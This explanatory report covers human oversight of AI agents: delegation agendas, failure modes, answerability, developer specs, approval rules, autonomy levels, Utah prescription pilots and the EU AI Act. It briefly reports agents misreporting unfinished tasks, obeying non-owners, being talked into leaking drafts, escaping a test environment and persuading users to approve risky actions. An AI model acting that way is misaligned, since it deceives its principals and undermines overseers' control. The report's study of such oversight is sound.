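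| Function | What the research leader does |
|---|---|
| Plan | Decides which mail the agent should handle and what she wants from it |
| Teach | Writes the agenda and sets up the agent's accounts |
| Monitor | Watches the agent work |
| Intervene | Stops the agent or overrules a reply |
| Learn | Reads the record of what it did and changes the agenda |

Monitoring suffers most as machines do more. She can't follow dozens of replies an hour and also do her research, and her attention would drift if she tried. So Baum and colleagues want her to put most of her effort into planning and teaching beforehand, and into learning afterwards.

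### An agenda for a research leader's mail

An agenda usually has four kinds of content: the purposes of the delegation, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh when no rule settles a case, and the conditions for asking. The research leader might begin with this:

| Part | What she writes |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine mail within two days. Protect my time for research and for supervising students. |
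| Limits | You may send routine replies and arrange or decline meetings. Never send unpublished work outside the group. |
| Considerations | I am responsible for my students' progress, and they often write at short notice. You can normally decline unsolicited media requests. I owe long-standing collaborators a personal reply. |
| When to ask | Ask me if two of these points conflict, if you are unsure, or before refusing the same student twice in a month. |

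Most of these rules come from roles she already has. She has a duty to her students as their supervisor, and a duty to protect unpublished work as a member of a research institution. Baum and colleagues suggest that software could supply such rules as defaults once it has a record of her roles. But roles can conflict, for example when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report.

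Suppose a student asks on Tuesday evening to meet the next day about a chapter that isn't working. The only free hour is one that a journalist asked for last week. Following the agenda, the agent gives the hour to the student. Without the agenda, it might have chosen the journalist, who asked first.

A researcher in Oslo has heard about the group's new paper and asks the agent for the draft. He is respected and has a good reason to read it, but the rule against sharing unpublished work has no exceptions, so the agent replies that it will pass on his request. Forwarding one draft might have been harmless, but half a dozen such favours could spread confidential work much further than the research leader would want.

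The third message is an interview request. The agent could normally decline it, but the journalist is a long-standing collaborator writing for a newspaper. Two of the considerations now conflict, so the agent asks the research leader what to do. Baum and colleagues use a similar case to argue that such rules are defaults. The permission to decline was sensible, but it stopped applying once the agent learned who the journalist was, and better wording couldn't have prevented that.

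#### A message the agenda didn't foresee

A fourth message looks easier than the first three. A colleague in another department asks whether Priya, a postdoctoral researcher in the group, could give a talk in November. Priya has told the research leader in a confidential email that she is applying for a job abroad that starts in October. The agent finds that email and replies that Priya will probably have left by then.

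Nothing in the agenda forbids this. Priya's plans aren't unpublished research, and she isn't a student. The reply is helpful and probably true. The agent had no reason to ask first, because no points conflicted and nothing about the request seemed uncertain. An escalation condition covers only the kinds of trouble its author thought of, so the research leader didn't see the draft, though she would have objected to it immediately.

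### Inspecting and revising

When the research leader finds this reply in the record on Friday, she adds a rule that the agent must not pass on what people have told her about themselves. The following week, a student in hospital asks for an extension, and the department wants to know why he needs one. The new rule stops the agent from explaining, even though he would be happy for it to. So she adds an exception for information that people want her to share.

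Baum and colleagues expect this revision to continue. Their working assumption is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's view that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. On that view, nobody could finish the list of rules. They call the cycle of writing, running and inspecting a spiral because each round should leave the agenda better than the last.

Inspecting the agent's replies can reveal commitments that the research leader had never put into words, such as how much she minds turning students away. It can also uncover choices that the agenda left open and give other people a chance to object. She might read a day's replies in the evening and review the pattern over a whole term with her students. She could also test a draft agenda on simulated mail before letting the agent answer anyone.

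The agent's software must let the person setting the rules include reasons and exceptions, and it must apply her changes promptly. Its records must also be readable enough for her to find patterns across a million machine-written justifications.

Developers also have to make the agent follow the agenda. They can train the model to respond to the reasons in it, build checks into how the agent chooses actions, or restrict the agent from outside. Outside restrictions are the simplest way to protect unpublished papers, because an agent that can't open the drafts can't send them. They wouldn't have helped Priya much, because the agent has to read the research leader's mail to answer it.

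### Four ways an agenda can fail

Priya's case is a failure of **specification**. The agent did nothing that the agenda ruled out, but the agenda left out something that mattered.

In a failure of **translation**, the principal writes a good agenda but the system doesn't turn it into something the agent can use. Suppose the mail program converts the research leader's sentence about her students into the rule "accept every meeting a student requests". The rule omits the reason behind her sentence, so the agent soon fills her week with students from other universities who want career advice.

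**Compliance** fails when the agent has the right rule and breaks it. For example, a stranger might claim to be a co-author in a dozen messages until the agent sends him the draft. Baum and colleagues cite a test of live agents by Shapira and others that found eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, and some reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

Finally, **inspection** fails if nobody reads the record. The research leader might skip it for two months and not learn that the agent has been refusing her students. Or she might read it regularly but see no pattern, because it only lists decisions one by one.

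Baum and colleagues hold the principal responsible for a careless agenda or a skipped inspection, and the agent's supplier responsible for failures of translation and compliance. An unreadable record is also the supplier's failure. This division is sensible, but the parties may disagree about which failure occurred. For example, if the agent refuses a student, the supplier can call the agenda vague, and the research leader can reply that any competent assistant would have understood it.

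### Answering for harm without being at fault

Suppose the research leader writes a good agenda and reads every record, but a confidential draft leaks in a way nobody could have foreseen. Nobody was careless, so this looks like a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues say she must still answer for the leak. They call this **strict moral answerability**, a term from earlier work by one of them, Kiener. "Strict" comes from criminal law, where a person can commit some offences without intending harm or being negligent.

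Answering in this sense means giving reasons to someone entitled to ask for them, such as the collaborator whose draft it was. The research leader might justify what happened by showing that nothing was wrong with it. She might instead offer an excuse, admitting that something went wrong but explaining why it would be unfair to blame her. She could also show that the harm lay outside her role or that the agent didn't cause it. If she has no such reply, she can at least apologise, and others can blame her.

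The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to the idea that people can be answerable without being at fault. He thinks people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and the research leader had no opportunity to foresee this leak. Kiener accepts the requirement but argues that the research leader met it earlier, when she had the opportunity to take precautions against leaks in general. Taking precautions is itself a way of responding to the reasons against leaks. Her role obliged her to take them, and she remained under that obligation even after she had met it.

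The strict account is attractive in April's case. She applied for a job, a biased program ranked her low, and Herbert, the executive who rejected her, couldn't explain the ranking. On this account, whoever at the company was responsible for guarding against discrimination still owes her an answer, even if it amounts to admitting that they bought a program they couldn't explain.

An answer may not be worth much to her, though, because giving reasons costs a company little, and Baum and colleagues leave open who should pay compensation. They do insist that holding one person more responsible doesn't make another less responsible, so the principal and the supplier may both owe a full answer for the same harm. They would rather have too many people answerable than none, though someone would then have to decide who answers first.

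### Luck, theatre and unfinished rules

Two research leaders could write identical agendas, and only one of them might receive the question about Priya. Baum and colleagues accept that their account redistributes moral luck instead of removing it, so that less depends on whether the agent happens to act well in a given case and more on whether the agenda happens to cover the cases that arise. They reply that the principal must answer for what the agent does however the cases turn out, but that an unlucky principal has an excuse if she couldn't reasonably have anticipated the problem. This treats the two leaders fairly when assigning blame, but luck still determines which of them has to explain herself to Priya.

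Agendas and logs can also create an illusion of control. A university might publish a thoughtful agenda, hold a review every month and never change how its agents behave. Baum and colleagues call this oversight theatre. They concede that their account can't prevent it, but say it makes the pretence easier to recognise, because an agenda without reasons is visibly inadequate, as is a review that ignores patterns. Somebody still has to look for these signs, and people inside the organisation may miss them, since feeling in control was a poor guide to actual control in Yan's experiment.

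The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can write down everything that matters. Baum and colleagues agree, and ask only that principals write down what they can and keep improving it. Written limits worked well in Yang and colleagues' tests, but those limits came from an answer key, whereas the research leader discovers hers partly by getting things wrong. Learning from mistakes is tolerable when the agent wrongly declines a meeting, because she can rebook it. But revising the agenda doesn't help Priya, because her colleague already knows that she is leaving.

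This inspecting and revising also takes time, and most people use an agent to save time. Baum and colleagues want organisations to treat these hours as part of the job. They say people should postpone using agents for high-risk work if the available software can't support a proper agenda, and they think the record so far suggests that it can't. They haven't tested whether principals who write agendas get better results than those who don't, which would be the most useful next test.

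### Would an employee need an agenda?

Managers have long delegated in roughly this way. In 1954 the management writer Peter Drucker described a manager who sets the goals and limits of a complex task, doesn't interfere while a subordinate carries it out, and assesses the result afterwards. Economists also have a theory of delegation, but it assumes that workers have interests of their own, which an employer can influence through pay, and a bonus is unlikely to improve an AI agent's work.

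A good human secretary wouldn't have needed a rule about Priya, because people who work in offices learn that job applications are confidential. If the research leader had doubts, she could have asked the secretary why discretion matters. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on this with an agent. It hasn't learned a profession by working in it or absorbed the group's unwritten customs, and a conversation may not change how it acts later. So its principal has to write down much of what an employee would pick up.

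The difference has probably narrowed. A current model can explain why a job search is confidential, and it can learn about a particular workplace from old messages and stored memories. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest guidance covers how models should use such context to understand what people want. Agents also ask questions.

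But a good explanation is weak evidence of what an agent will do during a busy morning. Baum and colleagues point to a 2025 study in which language models handled prepared ethical puzzles well but struggled to find the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Newer models may do much better, but Priya's case is a failure of this kind. If the research leader had asked the agent whether to reveal a postdoc's job search, it would probably have said no. The agent failed to connect a question about a talk with something Priya had told it in confidence.

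People also fail to act on what they know, so agents differ from employees only in degree in this respect. An agent is also easier to test than an employee, because the research leader can try her agenda on five hundred invented messages in an afternoon. This is a better check than asking the agent whether it understands, although she has to think of the right messages.

### Rules that developers write for everyone

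The company that trained the model has influenced how it behaves before the research leader writes any agenda. Several companies publish documents describing the behaviour they want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) combines a few "red-line principles" about human safety and rights with a long set of instructions addressed to the model.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It calls the first the foundation. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

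Faithfulness to intent is harder to define than obedience. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects two extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces that person's judgement with its own. One of OpenAI's examples is an angry email the user might later regret. If the research leader dictates one to her funder, the model can point out that she may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction as her decision. It can then take account of her distal reasons while leaving her to choose between them and her anger.

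Models don't always follow the Spec. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. When OpenAI tested models against an earlier version, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, while the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The tests also covered tone and personality, so many of the failures may have been trivial. Still, people relying on an agent can't assume it will do what its developer's document describes.

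#### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released in September 2026, puts more weight on when a model should give up. According to *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026), a model must fail at a task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code, and it must never resist correction or shutdown. When it works alone, it must have an agreed stopping condition and needs fresh permission to continue past that point.

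A model that followed such rules would probably have left the PocketOS database alone and, when its login credentials failed, reported the problem and left the job unfinished. Under the code, the contents of files, web pages and tool results also have no authority unless someone grants it. So if a stranger's email tells the research leader's agent that she has approved sending the draft, the agent should treat this as a claim, not as an instruction from her.

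Microsoft doesn't yet train its models on the draft code. It plans to revise the code towards the end of the year and use it to guide development from 2027. The code covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, so its protections don't extend to customers who use another company's model through Microsoft.

#### Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast. An agent with a discreet character might have protected Priya without a rule about job applications. But a principal can read and change a rule more easily than a character, and being able to do both matters for the kind of revision Baum and colleagues describe. The two approaches overlap, since OpenAI now wants its models to use judgement in cases their instructions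 don't cover.

### Whose control do these documents express?

OpenAI and Microsoft each put their own document above everyone else's instructions. Under Microsoft's draft, the policies of "operators" (the organisations and individuals that build products on its models) come next, and users' preferences come last. If the research leader's university provides the agent, her revised agenda therefore ranks third. The university could make the agent refer every media request to its press office, and she couldn't overrule it.

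This order makes sense partly because agents affect people besides their users. Few of us would want a model to help a user read a colleague's private mail just because the user asked. Meaningful human control also doesn't require the user's reasons to always take priority. A self-driving car, for example, follows the speed limit set by legislators even when its user would rather go faster.

But users can't replace the people who write these documents the way voters can replace legislators. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects AI whose control is concentrated "in the hands of a few". Yet OpenAI writes the Spec, which is the only source of top-level instructions in OpenAI's hierarchy. Microsoft invited the public to comment on its draft for six weeks, but the company still decides what to change.

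Users keep a good deal of control because many of the developer's rules are only defaults. OpenAI's Spec lets users explicitly override some principles, and context can override its weaker guidelines. However, the company can move a rule from one level to another. In October, it let users override the principle on controlling and communicating side effects, which previously only OpenAI could override. Mowshowitz acknowledges that this may make little practical difference, but it shows that the rules an agenda depends on can change while the agenda stays the same. The research leader would be wise to rerun her test messages after each update.

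Publishing the rules at least makes it possible to compare what an agent does with what its developer intended. Hennis advises organisations to treat Microsoft's code as evidence about the supplier, not as a control, because it doesn't guarantee how the models perform today.

Microsoft's draft also makes operators responsible for using its models appropriately, although Microsoft's code outranks the operators' policies. By Baum and colleagues' account, the company couldn't pass all the responsibility to operators. If the research leader wrote a sound agenda and the model failed to follow it, she and Microsoft would each be fully answerable to the person it harmed.

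## Choosing which actions need a person's decision

The research leader had told her agent to ask when it was unsure, but it revealed Priya's job search without flagging any doubt. A better condition would have depended on how the reply could affect Priya, not on the agent's confidence. Developers often tell agents to seek approval before "consequential" actions, but Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that reliably identifying such actions may be difficult.

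### What makes an action consequential

An action is **consequential** if the harm from getting it wrong would be large, hard to undo, or felt by people who did not agree to it. Someone drawing up a list of such actions can ask:

- How much harm could the action do?
- Can anyone reverse it, and how quickly and cheaply?
- How many people would it affect?
- Did those people agree to the risk?
- Does it change anyone's legal position, as signing a lease or refusing a job application does?
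- Could many such actions add up to something larger?

One worrying answer isn't always enough. Nobody can unsend a reminder about a dental appointment, but it hardly needs a manager's approval.

Whether an action needs a person's decision also depends on circumstances. If the clinic has three other recent backups, its agent can delete one without asking. Deleting the last backup does no immediate harm either, but a later mistake that would have meant redoing an hour's work could then destroy the clinic's records permanently. The rule for deleting backups should therefore depend on how many copies remain.

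The consequences of an email depend on who receives it and what it contains. If the clinic's agent writes "Yes, we accept" to a landlord, it may commit the clinic to five years' rent, while the same reply to a colleague's lunch invitation commits it to very little. An email can also expose a patient's notes. The manager could require approval for any email to the landlord and any attachment sent outside the clinic, and let the agent send the rest without approval.

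An agent's small actions can add up to a large effect. Suppose a shop owner lets an agent change any price by up to 1% without asking. An agent that checks competitors every ten minutes could make 69 successive cuts of 1% in a day, which would halve the price. Small increases across many products can also do harm. If a thousand products each go up by 20p and the shop sells 50,000 of these items a month, customers pay £10,000 a month more, though few of them would notice. A limit on each change prevents neither problem, so the owner also needs limits on the total, such as requiring approval when a price moves more than 5% from the last one a person approved, or when the shop's average price moves by more than 1%.

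Consent affects who should make the decision as well as whether the agent should ask. A user can accept a risk to her own files, but her approval counts for little if the files belong to a colleague. For the same reason, Priya was the best person to ask about her own job search.

### A rule for when to ask

A simple calculation, meant as an illustration and not an established formula, can help decide which consequential actions are worth asking a reviewer about. Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action, and *c* the burden of asking.

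If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the reviewer stops a share *d* of the wrong actions, so the expected loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*), but asking adds *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Suppose one of the clinic's doctors is ill and the agent drafts a message to all her patients. One such message in 200 contains a serious mistake, which costs the clinic £4,000 in missed appointments and staff time. Checking a message takes £2 of the manager's time. If the manager catches 80% of mistakes, a check prevents 0.005 × £4,000 × 0.8 = £16 of expected loss. This is more than the £2 it costs, so the agent should ask the manager to check the message.

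If she catches only 5% of mistakes, about the rate among Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, asking her prevents £1 of expected loss but costs £2. The message is still as risky, so she could forbid the agent to send it and write it herself, which would cost £12, including her own occasional mistakes. Or the agent could send it to a few patients first and wait an hour. The delay might cost £3, but a mistake might cost only £200 if those patients would ring the clinic about anything odd.

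| What the manager does | Expected cost if she catches 80% | Expected cost if she catches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the agent send the message | £20 | £20 |
| Requires her approval | £6 | £21 |
| Forbids it and writes the message herself | £12 | £12 |
| Has the agent send it to a few patients first | £4 | £4 |

So an inattentive reviewer weakens the case for asking and strengthens the case for forbidding the action or making it easier to reverse.

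The catch rate also depends on how often the agent asks. Suppose it sends two such messages a day and takes 98 routine actions, which go wrong just as often but cost only £20 when they do. If it asks only about the messages and the manager catches 80% of mistakes, she prevents £32 of expected loss a day, using £4 of her time. If it asks about all 100 actions and her catch rate falls to 5%, she prevents about £2.50 of expected loss a day, using £200 of her time.

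In practice, nobody will know these numbers precisely. The downside of asking should also include good actions the reviewer wrongly refuses. The rule still helps show which number to improve. A clearer prompt raises *d*, while a spending cap lowers *L* even when reviewers are inattentive.

### Decisions that should stay human anyway

The rule treats a human decision only as a way of catching errors. If an agent never made errors, *p* would be zero and the agent would never have to ask. Many people would still want a person to decide whether to send someone to prison or start a war.

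There are at least two good reasons to have a person make some decisions, even if an AI agent has a lower error rate. Some decisions, such as which disease a research director should fund work on, have no correct answer against which to measure errors. People may also be entitled to an explanation from whoever made a decision about them, such as when a hiring program ranks an applicant low.

In 2024, an international group of scientists called for a rule that no AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes this proposal and adds that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. People would at least need time and independent information, which organisations can provide more easily for a few decisions reserved for them than for hundreds.

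### Levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues classify agents by the role left to the user. They define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement, separate from what the agent can do. An agent that has only a calculator but runs unattended all day is therefore more autonomous than one that has dozens of tools but consults its user at every step. This means a developer can choose a low level of autonomy for a very capable agent.

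They illustrate five levels with the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports when asked | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and reads reports while the user analyses data | Edits the plan and takes over any task |
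| 3. Consultant | Leads the work and asks which topics to explore | Pauses it and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4. Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Answers its requests and specifies beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5. Observer | Plans, researches and writes the whole report | Reads the log or switches the agent off |

Feng and colleagues think level 4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions, but they worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions. They add that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous may be about as risky as one that needs none. The rule gives the same result, because approval reduces expected loss only to the extent that the reviewer catches mistakes.

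A single level is too coarse for most agents, though. The clinic manager might want to be an observer when her agent runs tests and an approver when it writes to patients. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) offers a more flexible scheme that separates permission to take part in an action from freedom to carry it out alone. Its levels run from A0, where the agent only observes, to A4, where it can pass some of its authority to other agents. At A2 it needs approval for every consequential action, and at A3 it can take such actions alone within set limits. Someone must still decide which actions are consequential.

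Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent along with evidence of how it behaves, and have to renew the certificate if the agent got new tools or moved to a new setting. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it alone and then add human help until it passed a set of tasks.

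This test partly measures skill, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An incompetent agent that never asks for anything would fail alone but pass with plenty of help, so it would receive a low autonomy level, even though its failure to ask might make it dangerous. Certifiers would also need to test whether the agent stops when it should.

### The case against full autonomy

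*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) would rule out the highest level of autonomy. Its scale ranks systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, then chooses tools, then decides whether to continue. At the top, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond limits that people set in advance.

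Mitchell and colleagues examined how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can give more help, but the risks to privacy, security and safety also grow. Steps that look safe one at a time can combine to cause harm. Safeguards cover only what their designers thought of, and an agent that writes its own code can create processes outside them. An agent that operates a computer through the normal user interface can also delete files or spend money without setting off any warning, because it appears to be the user. Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit from full autonomy to weigh against these risks.

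In a false alarm in 1980, American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident is a strong argument for human judgement where the stakes are enormous and the reviewer has a second source of information, but a much weaker one for routine tasks such as tidying spreadsheets.

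Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help people understand human intelligence and offset human error, and that very capable AI could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over an AI with general human-level abilities. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that the dangers are real, but defends agents that work within a delegated scope, have verified credentials and owe duties to their principals. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because an agent that can't exceed its scope isn't fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition.

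Researchers in this debate also disagree about what "fully autonomous" means. Feng and colleagues would apply the term to an agent that works unattended for a week inside a sealed test environment, and they think careful development of such agents may be justified. Mitchell and colleagues' definition would exclude that agent because people have limited what it can do. Anthropic's research agents showed that long unattended runs now have clear benefits. The benefits of an agent that can exceed its limits are much harder to see. But a developer has to show that the limits work, because the OpenAI agents that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 were supposed to have limits too.

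### Limits outside the model

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, proposes that companies treat AI models as they treat employees with access to important systems. Such employees can be a risk without being malicious, because they can make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence. A company already gives them identities, limits their privileges, logs their activity and confines them to parts of its systems. Nadella wants the same for models, and insists that the controls sit outside the model so that it can't bypass them. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, counts seven rules in the proposal, including the emergency brake. Free Press Journal's *'Assume AI Models Are Compromised'* reports that the rules also include tamper-proof logs and independent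 audits.

Outside controls reduce the loss an agent can cause without relying on a reviewer. If the agent's account can't delete the last backup, nobody has to catch a request to delete it. Permissions can also stop an agent from emailing anyone outside the clinic, but only a person or another model can judge whether an email is tactful or cruel.

Nadella accepts that companies should use models to check one another, but warns that this may leave one black box monitoring another. The warning is fair, but Anthropic's classifier did better than its human testers. A company could therefore use permissions for the limits it can state exactly and a classifier for some of the rest.

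Permissions also become less effective when agents deal with other organisations. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that all answer to one organisation, agents from several organisations that share agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. The clinic can restore a record that its own agents have damaged. If its agent books scans through a platform shared with local hospitals, the clinic can cancel a booking only if the platform's rules allow it. If the agent pays an unknown supplier's agent on the internet, the clinic may have no way to get the money back. The same mistake has more serious consequences in each successive setting, so an agent that could act freely inside the clinic may need approval outside it.

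Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, want regulators to require certain controls on the screen itself. Several countries already require marketing emails to include an unsubscribe button. After examining 22 agent systems, Feng and colleagues identified six features that the law could require:

- a visible record of the agent's plans, reasoning and actions;
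- controls to interrupt the agent or take over from it;
- a "watch mode", in which the user must supervise while the agent handles something sensitive, such as a bank's website;
- rules that users can write about which actions need approval;
- a memory that users can read and correct;
- a clear display of whether the agent is working in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and whether anything has leaked out.

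One recommendation is to start with features that companies have little commercial reason to provide. For instance, many products already display an agent's reasoning, but few report the condition of its sandbox. That report matters because a leak can give an otherwise harmless experiment real consequences.

User-written rules fit the definition of consequential actions best, because the clinic manager knows which letters could commit her to a lease. Feng and colleagues want these rules to override any setting that lets an agent approve its own actions. The law could guarantee her this option, but it couldn't make her choose the right rules. Watch mode has a similar weakness because, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, a user can sit in front of the screen without paying attention, like a driver whose car checks only that their hands are on the wheel.

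### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is testing a way of reducing human review as evidence builds up. In a twelve-month pilot, an app from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
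2. For up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the app has escalated.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which physicians begin in the loop and end up checking a fraction of cases afterward. They review cases daily in the second stage and sample them weekly in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

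The pilot also limits the harm from mistakes. The app chooses from preapproved skin treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne and oral drugs. One oral acne drug, isotretinoin, can cause severe birth defects, so excluding oral drugs prevents some of the worst errors even if a physician is careless. Patients give consent, and Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm from the app's output.

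#### What 100 clean cases can show

Suppose the 100 cases in the first stage contain no serious errors. If the app's true rate of serious errors is *r*, the chance of this is (1 − *r*)^100, which equals 5% when *r* is about 3%. So 100 clean cases give an upper bound of roughly 3% at 95% confidence. They can't rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, which would produce 100 clean cases about 90% of the time.

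For larger numbers, dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives nearly the same bound:

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Whether 3% is low enough depends on what an error costs. Suppose a physician's review costs $5 and catches 80% of errors. If an error causes sore skin and another appointment, at a total cost of $200, reviewing every prescription stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below 5 / (200 × 0.8), or about 3.1%. A hundred cases without an error are just about enough to show that. If an error costs $100,000, the rate has to fall below 1 in 16,000, which would take about 48,000 such cases to show. Short trials can therefore justify less review where errors are mild, but rare and severe errors call for limits such as the ban on oral drugs.

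Even the 3% bound holds only if physicians notice every error and later patients resemble the first hundred. If physicians notice only half the errors, the bound doubles to about 6%. They may also agree with the app partly because they have seen its answer, so a better test would have each physician write a prescription before seeing the app's.

The agreement target also allows some disagreements. Five in 100 cases would meet it, but the true disagreement rate could still be about 10%. Many of these disagreements might be harmless, since doctors also disagree with one another.

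Sampling is a slow way to find rare errors. If the app treated 1,000 people and made one serious error each month, a 10% sample would include one about every ten months. The first two stages take at least twelve weeks, so the pilot might end before a reviewer saw a serious error. Reviewing all side effects will catch some errors sooner, but not those that patients don't notice.

#### Stricter stages for riskier drugs

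Utah requires more evidence in a pilot that renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must review the first 250 requests before any renewal is issued and agree with more than 98% of the system's decisions. They review the next 1,000 after the system has acted, and must agree with more than 99%. The system must also refer a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

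In an earlier pilot, the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs. After about three months, the pilot was still in its first stage, with no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That reason is good for the first stage, but the state will need a different one when the system starts renewing prescriptions before a physician has seen them.

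## What laws on human oversight require

Utah's agreements specify how many prescriptions a physician must check, and when. General laws on human oversight are much vaguer. The European Union's AI Act lists what an overseer must be able to do, and data protection law in the EU and the UK has special rules for important decisions that no person has meaningfully reviewed. Lawmakers wrote these laws mainly for other systems, such as programs that score loan applications, but the laws also apply to some agents.

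### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts certain uses of AI in a "high-risk" class and divides the duties between two parties. The **provider** develops a system and puts it on the market. The **deployer** uses it for professional purposes. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things overseers must be able to do. Herbert, the executive who rejected April on the advice of a biased hiring program, would have needed all of them:

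| What the overseer must be able to do | What it would have meant for Herbert |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults | Know that the program might rank some groups unfairly, and notice if it did |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Remember that he was likely to accept a ranking without much thought |
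| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a low rank meant |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview April anyway |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Halt the program halfway through a batch without losing applications |

Herbert would have struggled with the first and third requirements because his program gave no reasons, although he could easily have interviewed April. The second requirement is the weakest of the five because knowing about automation bias doesn't necessarily prevent it.

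The provider has to make these things possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", but oversight must also match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A high-risk agent that takes hundreds of steps on its own should therefore need stronger oversight than a program that produces one score.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities. If each reviewer independently missed 20% of false matches, both would miss 4%. The real share may well be higher, because a lookalike who fools one reviewer can also fool the other.

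#### What the deployer owes

The deployer has to appoint the overseers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system;
- suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it seems to present a serious enough risk;
- keep the logs under its control, normally for at least six months;
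- tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions about them, or to help make them.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the overseer should be or how to do the job. The EU AI Act does specify what the overseer needs, but it lets the company choose the person and decide how much time to give them. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that many teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

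None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices.

### Which agents are high-risk?

An agent's legal class depends mainly on what people use it for, not on how autonomous it is. IAPP contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. Only the second is normally classed as high-risk, even if both run on the same model.

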